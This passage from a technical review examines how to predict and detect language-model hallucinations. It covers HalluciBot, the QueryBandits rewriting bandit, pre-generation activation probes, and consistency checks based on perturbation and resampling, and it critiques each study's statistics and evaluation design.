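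The retrieval result rests only on HalluciBot's scores. For the 948 flagged closed-book queries in the test set, the reported switch amounts to changing the format tag from "[ABSTRACTIVE]" to "[EXTRACTIVE]" and scoring the same question again. HalluciBot had learned the extractive tag entirely from SQuAD, where the passage always contained the answer, so it scored the new version as safer. Watson and colleagues do not report retrieving any passages for these queries or checking any new answers.

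In their data, giving the model a good passage had a far larger effect than any rewording. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 95.2% of SQuAD's validation questions correctly with the passage and 25.4% without it. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a search can return the wrong passage and some SQuAD questions make little sense on their own.

### QueryBandits: learning which rewrite to use

QueryBandits, from the same research group, chooses a rewriting strategy for each query and learns from the answers. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, revised the 2025 study and added further tests. The system has five strategies:

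- **Paraphrase:** change the words but keep the meaning.
- **Simplify:** remove nested clauses and complex syntax.
- **Disambiguate:** replace vague pronouns and dates with explicit ones.
- **Expand:** spell out details that the query implies.
- **Clarify terms:** add short definitions of jargon.

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. It has to balance using the option that looks best against trying others that might be better. The most successful version of QueryBandits uses a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling.

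1. GPT-4o tags the query for 17 linguistic features, producing a list x of zeros and ones.
2. For each strategy a, the algorithm keeps an estimate μ_a of how much each feature adds to the reward, with a measure of uncertainty Σ_a. It draws a random set of weights θ_a from a normal distribution with that mean and uncertainty.
3. It calculates x · θ_a for every strategy and picks the highest. A strategy with little data behind it has widely varying draws, so the algorithm still tries it occasionally.
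4. GPT-4o rewrites the query using that strategy and answers the new version.
5. The algorithm calculates a reward for the answer and updates μ_a and Σ_a for the chosen strategy only.

The reward is the weighted score from *What Makes a Good Query?*: 0.6 if a GPT-4o judge finds that the answer agrees with the reference, up to 0.3 for approximate text matching, and up to 0.1 for the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference.

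The table gives the main results. Accuracy is the average over 16 question sets. The win rate is the share of queries for which a method earned a strictly higher reward than no rewriting. EXP3 is a bandit algorithm that ignores the linguistic features.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rewriting | 68.1 | – |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2 | 44.9 |
| Always simplify | 68.2 | 50.1 |
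| Always disambiguate | 66.1 | 42.4 |
| Always clarify terms | 65.8 | 38.2 |
| Always expand | 61.9 | 27.2 |
| EXP3 | 75.6 | 86.5 |
| Thompson sampling with features | 76.6 | 87.5 |

The rise in accuracy from 68.1% to 76.6% is a more meaningful result than the 87.5% win rate, because most of the wins were on questions that GPT-4o already answered correctly. Without rewriting, it was wrong on about 32% of queries, so at least 55 of the 87.5 percentage points must come from queries it got right. On those, a win means only that the new answer resembled the reference text more closely. For example, if the reference is "Paris", "It is Paris" scores about 0.93 and "Paris" scores 1.

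That rise was measured on questions where rewording could plausibly help. Cho and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong in one to three of five rewordings. This excludes questions it got wrong in the original wording, so the study can't measure how often rewriting helps with the errors users encounter. When they used the original benchmark wordings and gave the bandit the option of leaving a query alone, it quickly converged on that option. They attribute this to memorisation of the benchmark questions. GPT-4o may also have interpreted the original wordings correctly, which would leave little for a rewrite to improve.

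The EXP3 results raise a more basic doubt. EXP3 ignores the features, so it can't match its strategy to the query. If the queries arrive in random order, its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the five fixed strategies' accuracies, which can't exceed the highest of them. Yet EXP3 beat the best fixed strategy on all 16 question sets, by an average of 6.7 points. With about 1,050 queries in each set, chance is not a credible explanation. Something besides the choice of strategy must have differed between the two kinds of run, perhaps the queries or the scoring. Until someone identifies it, the gain of 8.5 points is weak evidence for adaptive rewriting. Taken at face value, the results also suggest that the linguistic features added only about one point.

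On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, QueryBandits raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.7% to 88.8% using LinUCB, the best algorithm on this dataset. LinUCB picks the strategy with the highest plausible estimate. Thompson sampling with features, the best method overall, reached 85.2%. Without features it reached 88.7%, so the features apparently didn't help here.

### Does the reward measure truth?

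The reward measures agreement with a reference answer, and does so fairly well. On 1,000 human-labeled examples, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.97. Five language models acting as judges agreed with one another on about 90% of verdicts. But the reward gives "I don't know" the same score as an invented fact, and it is no more reliable than the reference answer.

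In the researchers' example, GPT-4o counts eight integers between 6 and 74/5 (14.8). When an expanded version of the question makes the bounds explicit, it gives the reference answer, nine. The researchers describe the original lower bound as ambiguous, and eight is correct if 6 is excluded. In that case, the rewrite improved the reward by clarifying the question, without correcting any false belief.

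QueryBandits needs reference answers to calculate its reward, which also limits its use. Cho and colleagues describe it as learning online, meaning from each new query, but a real service has no reference answers for new questions. The service could train the bandit on old questions and then stop updating it, or use human feedback or a judge that doesn't need a reference, though the study tests none of these.

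### Asking the user, or declining to answer

If lack of specificity really is the largest risk factor, automatic rewriting is poorly suited to fixing it, because software can't supply a missing date or place without guessing what the user meant. The "expand" prompt in QueryBandits calls for a placeholder such as "[TIMEFRAME]" when a detail is missing. Ambiguity had the lowest weight of all the features for this strategy, which suggests that expansion is a poor choice for ambiguous queries.

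A service can get a missing detail by asking the user a clarifying question. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson and colleagues suggest sending high-risk queries either to a clarifying step or to retrieval, though they didn't test this. A HalluciBot score alone doesn't indicate which to use, but the linguistic tags might. The service should ask the user about a vague query and run a search for a clear query about an obscure fact. Since every question takes the user's time, the service should probably ask only when the query's plausible readings lead to different answers.

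When neither option is available, the service can decline to answer. Whether it should depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. Answering with an error probability of e then has an expected value of (1 − e) − c·e, so declining is better when

e > 1 / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the service should decline only when the risk of error exceeds 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the limit is 10%. HalluciBot's tuned threshold corresponds to an error rate of roughly 7% per answer, so a service that declined there would implicitly treat an error as about 13 times as harmful as a correct answer is useful. That might suit questions about drug doses, but it would be too cautious for trivia.

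HalluciBot's label is also a poor basis for declining to answer. For about half of the positive labels in the test set, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the original question correctly and failed only on rewordings. Even a system that predicted the label perfectly would therefore withhold a correct answer about half the times it declined.

### Should users answer for risky queries?

The idea that HalluciBot could measure "user accountability" assumes that users cause many of the errors. Watson and colleagues don't specify what the consequences would be, but an institution could use such a measure to penalise people who submit risky queries, for example by limiting their access. This might encourage more careful wording if careless wording were the main cause of the errors and users could tell what to fix.

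Many errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo got all six answers wrong for about a third of the closed-book questions, so none of the wordings tried would have helped. The SQuAD results also support this, because adding a passage raised accuracy by about 70 points without changing the user's question.

In HalluciBot's published predictions, one user's short, clear question, "How was color introduced in film?", received a risk score of 85.4%. Its five rewordings scored between 90.2% and 98.8%, so the user had already chosen the wording with the lowest score. A penalty would fall on people who ask clear questions about difficult subjects, and they could often avoid it only by asking about something easier.

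## Can the model's internal state replace perturbation?

HalluciBot estimates risk from a query's wording, and perturbation estimates it from trial answers. A probe uses the activations the language model computes while processing the query, before it writes the first token of an answer.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each token, every layer produces a new list of several thousand numbers. The list at the last token of the query, h, feeds directly into the model's choice of the first token of its answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error:

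p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To train it, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers and save h for each question. They then adjust the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the questions the model got wrong and low for the others.

A model about to answer "Canberra" has probably retrieved that name by the end of the question. Retrieving a familiar fact could leave a different pattern in the activations than failing to find one and guessing. Some evidence from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) fits this idea. The paper trained probes on six open models to predict whether they would answer correctly. The probes did poorly in the early layers, and their performance levelled off around the middle layers. They usually gave questions a lower chance of success when the model replied "I don't know" than when it attempted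 an answer and got it wrong.

Ji and colleagues found that a probe was 80% accurate at distinguishing requests about BBC headlines from 2020, which were probably in Llama 2's training data, from requests about headlines from 2024. They matched the two sets for length and general meaning, but headlines four years apart mention different people and events, so the probe may partly have detected the period.

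Their main experiment covered 15 kinds of task, such as question answering and translation, from more than 700 datasets. The probe predicted with an average accuracy of 84.3% whether Llama 2 would hallucinate. The labels came from three automatic metrics, and a response counted as good or bad only when all three agreed, so the 84.3% is probably the accuracy on fairly clear-cut cases.

### Training on an error rate

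Many probes learn from labels based on one greedily decoded answer per query. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* that such labels are a poor measure of risk. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 30% and each of seven wrong answers with a probability of 10%. Greedy decoding picks the correct answer, so the label is "no error", although 70% of sampled answers would be wrong. Conversely, if the model gives each of two wordings of the correct answer with a probability of 30% and a wrong answer with a probability of 40%, greedy decoding picks the wrong answer, so the label is "error", although 60% of sampled answers would be correct.

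Their target is the share of wrong answers among N = 10 answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

ŷ = (1/N) Σ_j Z_j

where Z_j is 1 if answer j is wrong and 0 if it is right. This resembles p_h, except that all ten answers are to the same wording. They prove that ŷ equals the true error rate on average and that no other unbiased estimate from the same answers varies less. This is a standard result about coin flips, and it assumes that the marking is correct. Ten flips are still not many: at a true error rate of 30%, the standard error is about 0.14.

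A greedy label suits a service that uses greedy decoding, because it describes the answer users will receive. The error rate is the better target for a service that samples.

The second change is to the probe itself. A simple probe might average the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, which can drown out a few decisive ones, such as a rare name. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If h_j is the list of activations at token j and q is a list of numbers learned in training, then

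α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

h̄ = Σ_j α_j h_j

and the probe calculates p from h̄ as before. For example, if q · h_j is 2 for one token and 0 for two others, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training minimises

−[ŷ ln p + (1 − ŷ) ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals ŷ, so a query with three wrong answers out of ten pulls the prediction towards 0.3.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 4 E2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset. Every prompt contained a passage, so the experiment tests reading more than memory. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models and multiplied by 100. The last row uses the best of four methods for each model. Three of these methods use the activations or token probabilities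 of the finished answer, and the fourth is a probe trained on error rates.

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt length | 53.8 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 53.8 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| Simple probe | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Attention probe, greedy label | 74.9 | 70.8 | 62.2 |
| Attention probe, error-rate target | 78.0 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
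| Best method after generation | 82.6 | 73.4 | 71.5 |

The attention probe accounts for most of the improvement. Switching to the error-rate target added another two or three points of AUROC, with increases in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, both on HotpotQA, the scores are identical to two decimal places, which is unlikely for separately trained probes and may be a copying error. The paper also gives two results for Llama 2 on HotpotQA with ten sampled answers, 65.5 in the main table and 59.1 in a test of sample size. The set-ups appear to be the same, but the results differ by 6.4 points, so a gain of two or three points is uncertain, although its direction is fairly consistent.

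The error-rate target did not help with multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it cut the attention probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 74.4 to 57.0, below the 60.2 achieved using prompt length alone. The target also depends on marking answers as right or wrong. When the researchers replaced the error rate with the answers' average dissimilarity to the reference text, the average AUROC on SQuAD fell from 79.5 to 54.7.

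### How much does the finished answer add?

Miftakhova and Zaytsev report that the best pre-generation probe trails the best post-generation method by an average of 4.32% on SQuAD and 6.55% on HotpotQA. These percentages are evidently AUROC points, since the paper's table gives gaps of 4.6 and 6.5 points, though the SQuAD figures differ slightly. On Natural Questions the gap is only half a point.

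The averages cover large differences between models. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the post-generation probe is ahead by 13.9 points, and the pre-generation probe's score of 58.8 is slightly worse than the 59.5 for prompt length. For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the pre-generation probe is ahead by 4.2 points. This is possible because the post-generation probes read activations only at the answer's tokens. A detector that used both the query and the answer might beat either probe.

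When a model samples its answers, a pre-generation score can be expected to predict errors less well than a check that uses the answer. The score describes only the query, so it cannot separate right answers to that query from wrong ones. Suppose half of all queries have an error rate of 20% and the other half 80%. Even a perfect forecast of those rates would have an AUROC of only 0.80 on sampled answers. A check that uses the answer is not subject to this limit.

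Long answers and reasoning should widen the gap because more of the outcome depends on steps the model has not yet taken. If a solution has ten steps and each has an independent 3% chance of error, 26% of solutions will fail, and which ones cannot be predicted from the query. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but a small probe would still have to predict the model's reasoning. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) attempts something similar by training a second model to predict the distribution of an answer's activations from the prompt's activations.

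In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on mathematics problems and took the most common of five answers. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

That fall is less certain than it looks, because the AUROC is an average over three test sets and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Better evidence comes from a set of nearly 3,000 competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Over the same range of effort, probes could still predict how hard the problems were for human students, with a correlation of about 0.83. Reasoning evidently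 let the model solve many problems that people find hard, and its activations at the end of the prompt predicted human difficulty better than its own chance of success.

The results on longer answers are mixed. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tested three models on RAGTruth, which contains long answers based on retrieved documents. The attention probe averaged 62.9 before generation, and the best post-generation method averaged 63.4. The gap almost disappeared because the post-generation methods also did badly at finding errors, even with the finished answer available.

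Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes on Hindi or English and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.92 at the last token of the prompt and 0.95 at the last token of the answer. These figures are uncertain because the models answered so few questions correctly. Mistral 7B got less than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions right, so its AUROC depends on at most 22 correct answers.

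### Self-knowledge or a difficult question?

Activations also encode the question's topic and style, so a probe may rely on the same shortcuts in the question as a text classifier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this by comparing a probe with a classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text.

Their unusually simple probe uses the difference between the model's average activations on questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie in the direction of that difference. They trained both methods on TriviaQA and tested them on other datasets without retraining. The table gives AUROC averaged over six models.

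| Test set | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text classifier was slightly better on TriviaQA, but the probe was much better on most of the new datasets. This is good evidence that activations carry information about the model that the question's text does not, and it strengthens the doubts about how well HalluciBot would transfer. Neither method was much better than chance on GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning.

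An experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests that models nevertheless share some of the signal. A probe on Mistral 7B's activations predicted Llama 2's hallucinations in question answering with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for a probe on Llama 2's own activations. Mistral's activations contain no direct information about what Llama 2 knows, so the Mistral probe must have relied on features that make a question hard for both models.

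### Scores that need no training

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use no labelled questions. They prompt the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer the query accurately, and measure the probability of "yes" without generating a reply. Their method, Internal Confidence, calculates this probability at several layers and tokens and takes a weighted average. The weights are largest at the last layer and last token and shrink with distance d in proportion to exp(−d²). Averaged over TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.60 for Phi-3-mini, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-14B.

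They also tested whether the probability a model assigns to the words of the query predicts errors. Their measure, which they call predictive entropy, sums −ln P over every token in the prompt, where P is the probability the model gave that token. It was close to chance on SciQ, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53, and reached 0.59 on TriviaQA. A model can assign high probability to a question's wording and still be unable to answer it.

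Prompt entropy did better on GSM8K, at 0.64 to 0.66, but this is probably because it is summed over tokens and so grows with the length of the problem. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, scored only 0.53 to 0.54.

### Benchmark artefacts

Probes can get high AUROCs because of how researchers build the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 methods on six datasets, using up to 12 models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model's activations. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

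The other two datasets contain freely written answers. The best established probe and DRIFT both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, although the text score reached 0.77 there. On RAGTruth, most methods were near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. DRIFT also transferred badly, scoring 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench.

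These probes read answers, so the results do not directly undermine probes that read only the query, which contains no answer to leak. Query probes can still rely on superficial cues in the question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used only one such cue, prompt length, as a baseline, and it is a weak one. In the coding tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, length predicted the success of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with an AUROC of 0.64, a classifier based on the words in the problem reached 0.86, and the probe reached 0.91. A text classifier trained on the same SQuAD prompts might therefore account for much of the attention probe's 78 points.

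### Probes compared with perturbation

| | Probe on the query | Perturbation at question time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal activations | Text input and output |
| Extra computation per query | Almost none | Paraphrases and several trial answers |
| Labelled questions | Hundreds to thousands | None to rank queries, some to calibrate |
| New language model | Needs retraining | Works, but may need recalibrating |
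| New kind of question | Often much less accurate | No learned weights to transfer |

A probe adds little computation because the model has to process the query anyway before answering. Training the probe takes more, but a manageable amount. Miftakhova and Zaytsev needed ten answers to each of 8,456 SQuAD training questions, about 85,000 in all, compared with HalluciBot's 2.2 million. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one answer per question and got robust results from as few as 160 questions.

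The company that runs a closed model could offer a probe's score as part of its service. Otherwise, an open model's internal state can sometimes substitute for that of the model being tested, as Mistral's did for Llama 2's. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does the same after generation, using the activations of an open "observer" model to help judge another model's answer.

Even for users with full access to the model, a probe trained on one task may work poorly on another. When Ji and colleagues trained a probe on translation and tested it on question answering, its accuracy was 37.5%, worse than a coin flip. Perturbation, in turn, works less well on questions that depend on a passage.

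Gradients may show how sensitive a model is to the query without any rewording. A gradient describes how the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, would respond to small changes in the input. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gradient for the prompt's embeddings, measures how closely it aligns with them, and associates unusually weak alignment with hallucination. The calculation needs one backward pass through the model and no trial answers, but it too requires access to the model's internals.

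No published study appears to test a pre-generation probe against paraphrasing on the same questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares probes with the consistency of repeated answers, but it applies the probes to finished answers and does not reword the queries. In the closest comparison, Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence against methods that use one or more answers from Qwen2.5-14B. AUROC values are multiplied by 100.

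| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Seconds per query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal Confidence, before generation | 71.9 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Semantic entropy, from repeated answers | 72.3 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 133–152 |
| Best answer-based method on each dataset | 78.1 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 12–25 |

Internal Confidence roughly matched semantic entropy on average, in a few thousandths of the time. The best answer-based methods were more accurate on all three datasets, by six to nine points on the factual questions. Since Wang and Zhang found that rewording has no general advantage over resampling, a good probe might well match perturbation on familiar kinds of question, but this inference combines results from different models and test sets. A direct test would compare the two methods on one open model, using the same questions for both and including some unlike the probe's training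 data. It should also include a text classifier, to show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the question's wording alone.

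## Which errors does instability reveal, and which does it miss?

Disagreement among trial answers can expose an error only if at least one answer differs from the rest. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q under every wording, independently each time. All six trials will then give that answer with probability q⁶, which is under 2% when q is 0.5 but 74% when q is 0.95. Errors are therefore harder to detect when the model strongly favours one wrong answer, and how strongly it does so should depend on why it errs.

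| Cause of the error | Invented example | Expected pattern across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The birth year of an obscure botanist | A different guess each time |
| Sensitivity to wording | A fact the model gives for "founded" but not for "established" | Right and wrong answers mixed |
| Learned misconception | A popular myth about an animal | The same wrong answer |
| Outdated knowledge | A prime minister who has since left office | The same wrong answer |
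| Faulty reasoning | A word problem with a tricky condition | Varied if the slip is random, the same if the model misreads the problem |
| Slip midway through a long answer | One wrong date in a biography | Different slips in different answers |

Experiments support some of these expectations, but models repeat their guesses far more often than the first row suggests.

### How many errors persist?

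In the HalluciBot data, GPT-3.5 Turbo got all six wordings wrong for a fifth of the queries. These queries account for 56% of all its wrong answers, as calculated from the counts that Watson and colleagues published.

Rewording the query barely changed this when the model had to answer from memory. The table shows the share of queries for which all six answers were wrong, first when the model answered the original wording six times and then when it answered each of six wordings once.

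| Format | Same wording (%) | Reworded (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extractive | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Closed-book | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| All queries | 21.7 | 20.6 |

Asking a closed-book question in six different wordings was no more likely to produce a correct answer than asking the original question six times. Rewording did help on multiple-choice questions, but there a model that changes its guess can pick the right option by luck.

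However, a model that names six different wrong towns gets the same error rate as one that names the same wrong town six times, although only the second has made a consistent error. Watson and colleagues recorded whether the six answers to each query agreed, but their tables don't show how often the answers were both wrong and the same. The closed-book figure of about a third is therefore only an upper limit on consistent error, and it includes some correct answers that the matching rule rejected.

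Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured consistency more directly in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 open models with at most 30 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Each question had a fixed set of options, and they recorded which one the model chose under 10 to 50 variations of the prompt. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different prompts lead to different answers to individual questions, even if overall accuracy is similar.

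Their first measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different choices. The second, self-consistency, is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice on a single question. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If a model's choices are split between two options, it has to choose one of them under about 89% of the prompts to reach that threshold. They classify answers below the threshold as "randomness", even if they are correct under the benchmark's default prompt.

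Average accuracy can hide a lot of instability. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, shuffling the answer options barely changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat, with a standard deviation of less than half a point. But the model's choice changed at least once for 61% of the questions.

The published accuracies and ambiguities also give a minimum rate of consistent error. If the ambiguity is α, the model made the same choice under every prompt on a fraction 1 − α of the questions. The fraction it always got right cannot be more than its average accuracy, A. So it must have chosen the same wrong option every time on at least 1 − α − A of the questions. The table gives this minimum as a percentage of all questions.

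| Model | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-30B | 54 | 15 | 22 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 45 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44 | 9 | 34 |

For at least 72% of its errors on TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct picked the same wrong choice under all 50 prompts. Such consistency is expected because TruthfulQA's questions are designed around popular myths. For example, the model consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

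The two Llama chat models have almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, about 35%, but Ganesh and colleagues found much more randomness in the older one. Steadier models can also be more dangerous. In one question about a pregnant woman, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how the researchers ordered the options. The base version, which lacks the training that turns it into a chat assistant, switched between answers. A disagreement score would flag the base model but miss the Instruct model's consistent error.

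The results probably differ between benchmarks partly because the perturbations differed. The researchers shuffled the six example questions that precede the real one in TruthfulQA, shuffled the answer options in Med-HALT, and paraphrased the text in Wiki-FACTOR. Shuffling the examples doesn't change the question, so TruthfulQA's errors might look less persistent if someone reworded the questions. The Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases may have changed too much, since nobody checked that they kept the original meaning.

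Ganesh and colleagues then examined four scores that people use to detect hallucinations, including the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. For each model, they compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and of consistent and inconsistent answers. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, while the difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in six. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly with consistency, and none did with correctness.

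They conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. This is a little too strong, given the six significant results for correctness, and a difference in averages does not show how well a score separates individual answers. But the TruthfulQA result is a clear warning against relying on these methods for questions that invite misconceptions.

### Guesses that do not vary

Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* that a model's answers often do not vary widely even when it has no knowledge of the subject. They sorted answers into three classes: aligned text agrees with the model's knowledge, misaligned text contradicts it, and fabricated text concerns something outside it. To obtain fabrications, they asked about concepts and people that do not exist.

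They then tested SelfCheckGPT, which relies on resampled answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned and fabricated answers it caught.

| Model | Questions: misaligned | Questions: fabricated | Biographies: misaligned | Biographies: fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 17.6 | 98.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.0 | 50.0 | 92.0 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 39.8 | 98.4 | 15.6 |

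Resampling caught most contradictions of things the model knew and missed many of its inventions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to models inventing the same thing repeatedly. An unfamiliar name can suggest one particular answer. If a fictional drug has a name ending in "-cillin", for instance, a model may call it an antibiotic every time. The same can happen with real people. Llama 2 was asked which top-ranked tennis player is the daughter of Melanie Molitor, and in ten attempts it always answered Serena Williams. (The correct answer is Martina Hingis.)

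These results overstate the problem for ordinary questions. On TriviaQA, where the subjects are real, SelfCheckGPT caught between 78% and 92% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the model. SelfCheckGPT resamples the original wording, so the experiment does not show whether the answers would still have agreed if the question had been reworded. The question set contains exactly as many misaligned answers as aligned ones for each model, so the researchers must have selected or constructed some of them, and those may be easier to catch than spontaneous errors.

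Lee and colleagues' own method, SHINE, perturbs the names instead of resampling. It needs a finished answer and access to the model's embeddings. The software adds random noise to the embeddings of the names and noun phrases in the question, wherever they appear in the question or answer, and recalculates the probability of every token in the answer. If P is the original distribution at some position and P̂ the new one, the size of the change is

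KL(P‖P̂) = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t) / P̂(t))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. In a pilot with 36 answers, the average change was 0.92 for aligned text and 1.36 for misaligned text, but only 0.21 for fabrications. A model that knows nothing about a name will write much the same answer when the name is blurred, which is also the idea behind masking the details of a query.

A second measurement, the change in each token's probability when noise is added to the name in the query, separates contradictions from faithful answers. Noise usually makes the tokens of a faithful answer less probable, because they depended on the name, whereas some tokens in a contradictory answer become more probable. One pilot answer wrongly listed fever and toothache among the uses of the cold remedy Mucinex, and those words became more probable when the researchers added noise to the drug's name.

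On the question set, SHINE correctly classified 83% to 88% of fabricated answers, but only 65% to 74% of misaligned answers and 73% to 76% of aligned ones. With Llama 2, it wrongly flagged 27% of the aligned answers, twice as many as SelfCheckGPT. On TriviaQA, its average accuracy was less than one point above SelfCheckGPT's for all four models.

The method itself also creates some of the separation. SHINE adds less noise to names to which the model assigns low probability, so unfamiliar names will tend to produce smaller changes whatever the answer contains. The pilot still found a large gap with equal noise, but it had only 12 answers per class. Lee and colleagues could not run the main test on Qwen2.5 7B because it declined most questions about things that don't exist, which suggests that this kind of fabrication depends a good deal on how developers train a model to refuse.

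### Facts that the model has but does not use

A model can also answer wrongly despite having the relevant facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) describes a question about a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The candidates are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway, perhaps because its training text linked him more strongly with the label.

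To test this explanation, the researchers further trained three models on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. They varied how often certain facts appeared for one person in each pair relative to the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models shifted towards the person who had appeared more often with the fact. So frequency can create such a preference, at least for invented facts added late in training.

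Their detector removes parts of the query to find which clue the answer depends on. It needs an existing answer, y_c, and a rival answer, y_a, and works in four steps.

1. Calculate the margin m = ℓ(y_c) − ℓ(y_a), where ℓ is the model's average log-probability per token of an answer.
2. Neutralise each keyword in turn, by replacing its embedding with an average one, and record how far the margin moves.
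3. Remove an influential keyword and repeat the measurements on those that remain.
4. Feed the measurements to a classifier trained on answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong.

If the model was wrong, removing the misleading clue should switch its answer to the correct candidate, whereas if it was right, removing the decisive clue should leave neither candidate clearly favored. In practice, the second round of removals adds only about two points of AUROC on ScientistQA, a set of questions about which of two scientists fits a description.

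The table compares the detector with two methods based on repeated answers, using Llama 3.1 8B. "Facts known" is the subset of ScientistQA where a separate test showed that the model had the relevant facts. The questions in DROP are about a given passage, and many require counting or arithmetic.

| Method | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
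| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.747 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.503 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance on ScientistQA, even when the model had learned the relevant facts. Keyword removal did far better, but the comparison is uneven because keyword removal is trained on labelled answers and uses the model's internal state, and one of its two candidate answers on ScientistQA is always correct. A service would have to find the alternative answer itself, and an alternative that is also wrong would be of little use. The detector also transfers unevenly across datasets. With Llama, it scored 0.709 on DROP after training on TriviaQA, compared with 0.919 after training on DROP.

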